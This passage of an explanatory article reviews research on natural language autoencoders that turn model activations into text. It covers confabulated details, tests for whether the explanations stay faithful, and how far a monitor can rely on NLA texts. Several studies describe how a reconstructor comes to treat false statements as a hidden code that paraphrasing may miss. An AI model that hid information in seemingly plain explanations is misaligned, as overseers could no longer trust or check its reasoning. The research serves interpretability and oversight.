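Two measures kept the text readable. Before joint training, the verbaliser learned to reproduce summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the reconstructor learned to recover activations from the same summaries. After this independent training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised that to between 60% and 80%, while a KL penalty kept the verbaliser close to its starting version. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as reconstruction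 improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a private code in their system too, though they haven't observed one.

### Testing whether the words carry their ordinary meaning

If the two models were using a code based on word choice or order, rewording the text should break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and this drop didn't grow during training.

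They also edited explanations to test whether this would change the target model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited the rest of the explanation to match. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

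The explanations also led to a discovery the researchers could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

Individual claims were much less reliable. The explanations often made false claims about the input, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training while the writing got worse. Broad themes were more accurate than details. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes.

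### Useful text with false details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model, given only an explanation, picked the true continuation of the source text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. But the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the explanations. Some unsupported claims may still be right about the activation, since a model can represent things that its input doesn't state. Others were plainly wrong. For example, one source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

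When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more informative, in that they were better at separating similar texts. Rewarding the verbaliser for helping to predict a range of possible activations, rather than a single one, kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in errors.

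False details survive because the reconstructor may not depend on them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed specific claims in a released NLA's explanations one at a time, and reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements as a code, much as the German translator relied on "punk". Dingeto exposed these codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. The share of coded statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Paraphrasing could miss such a code, because a paraphrase of a false statement keeps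 the false claim.

An explanation can also identify its activation without describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 test of how well a monitor can use NLA texts, compared each true explanation with explanations of other activations, and the true one won all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with fluent versions of itself in which one, two or four claims had been falsified, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a philosophical analysis from 2026, argues that a faithful explanation must correctly describe the role an activation plays in producing the output. Changing the activation, as in the rabbit experiment, tests that role directly, which reconstruction doesn't do.

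Rewarding true claims directly helps if developers do it sparingly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for 500 steps, then for 50 more in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the NLAs clearly got worse only at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they used the same reward throughout a long run, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

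When Bazzani and Mossing trained on reconstruction alone, all of their test scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations revealed less about when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem.
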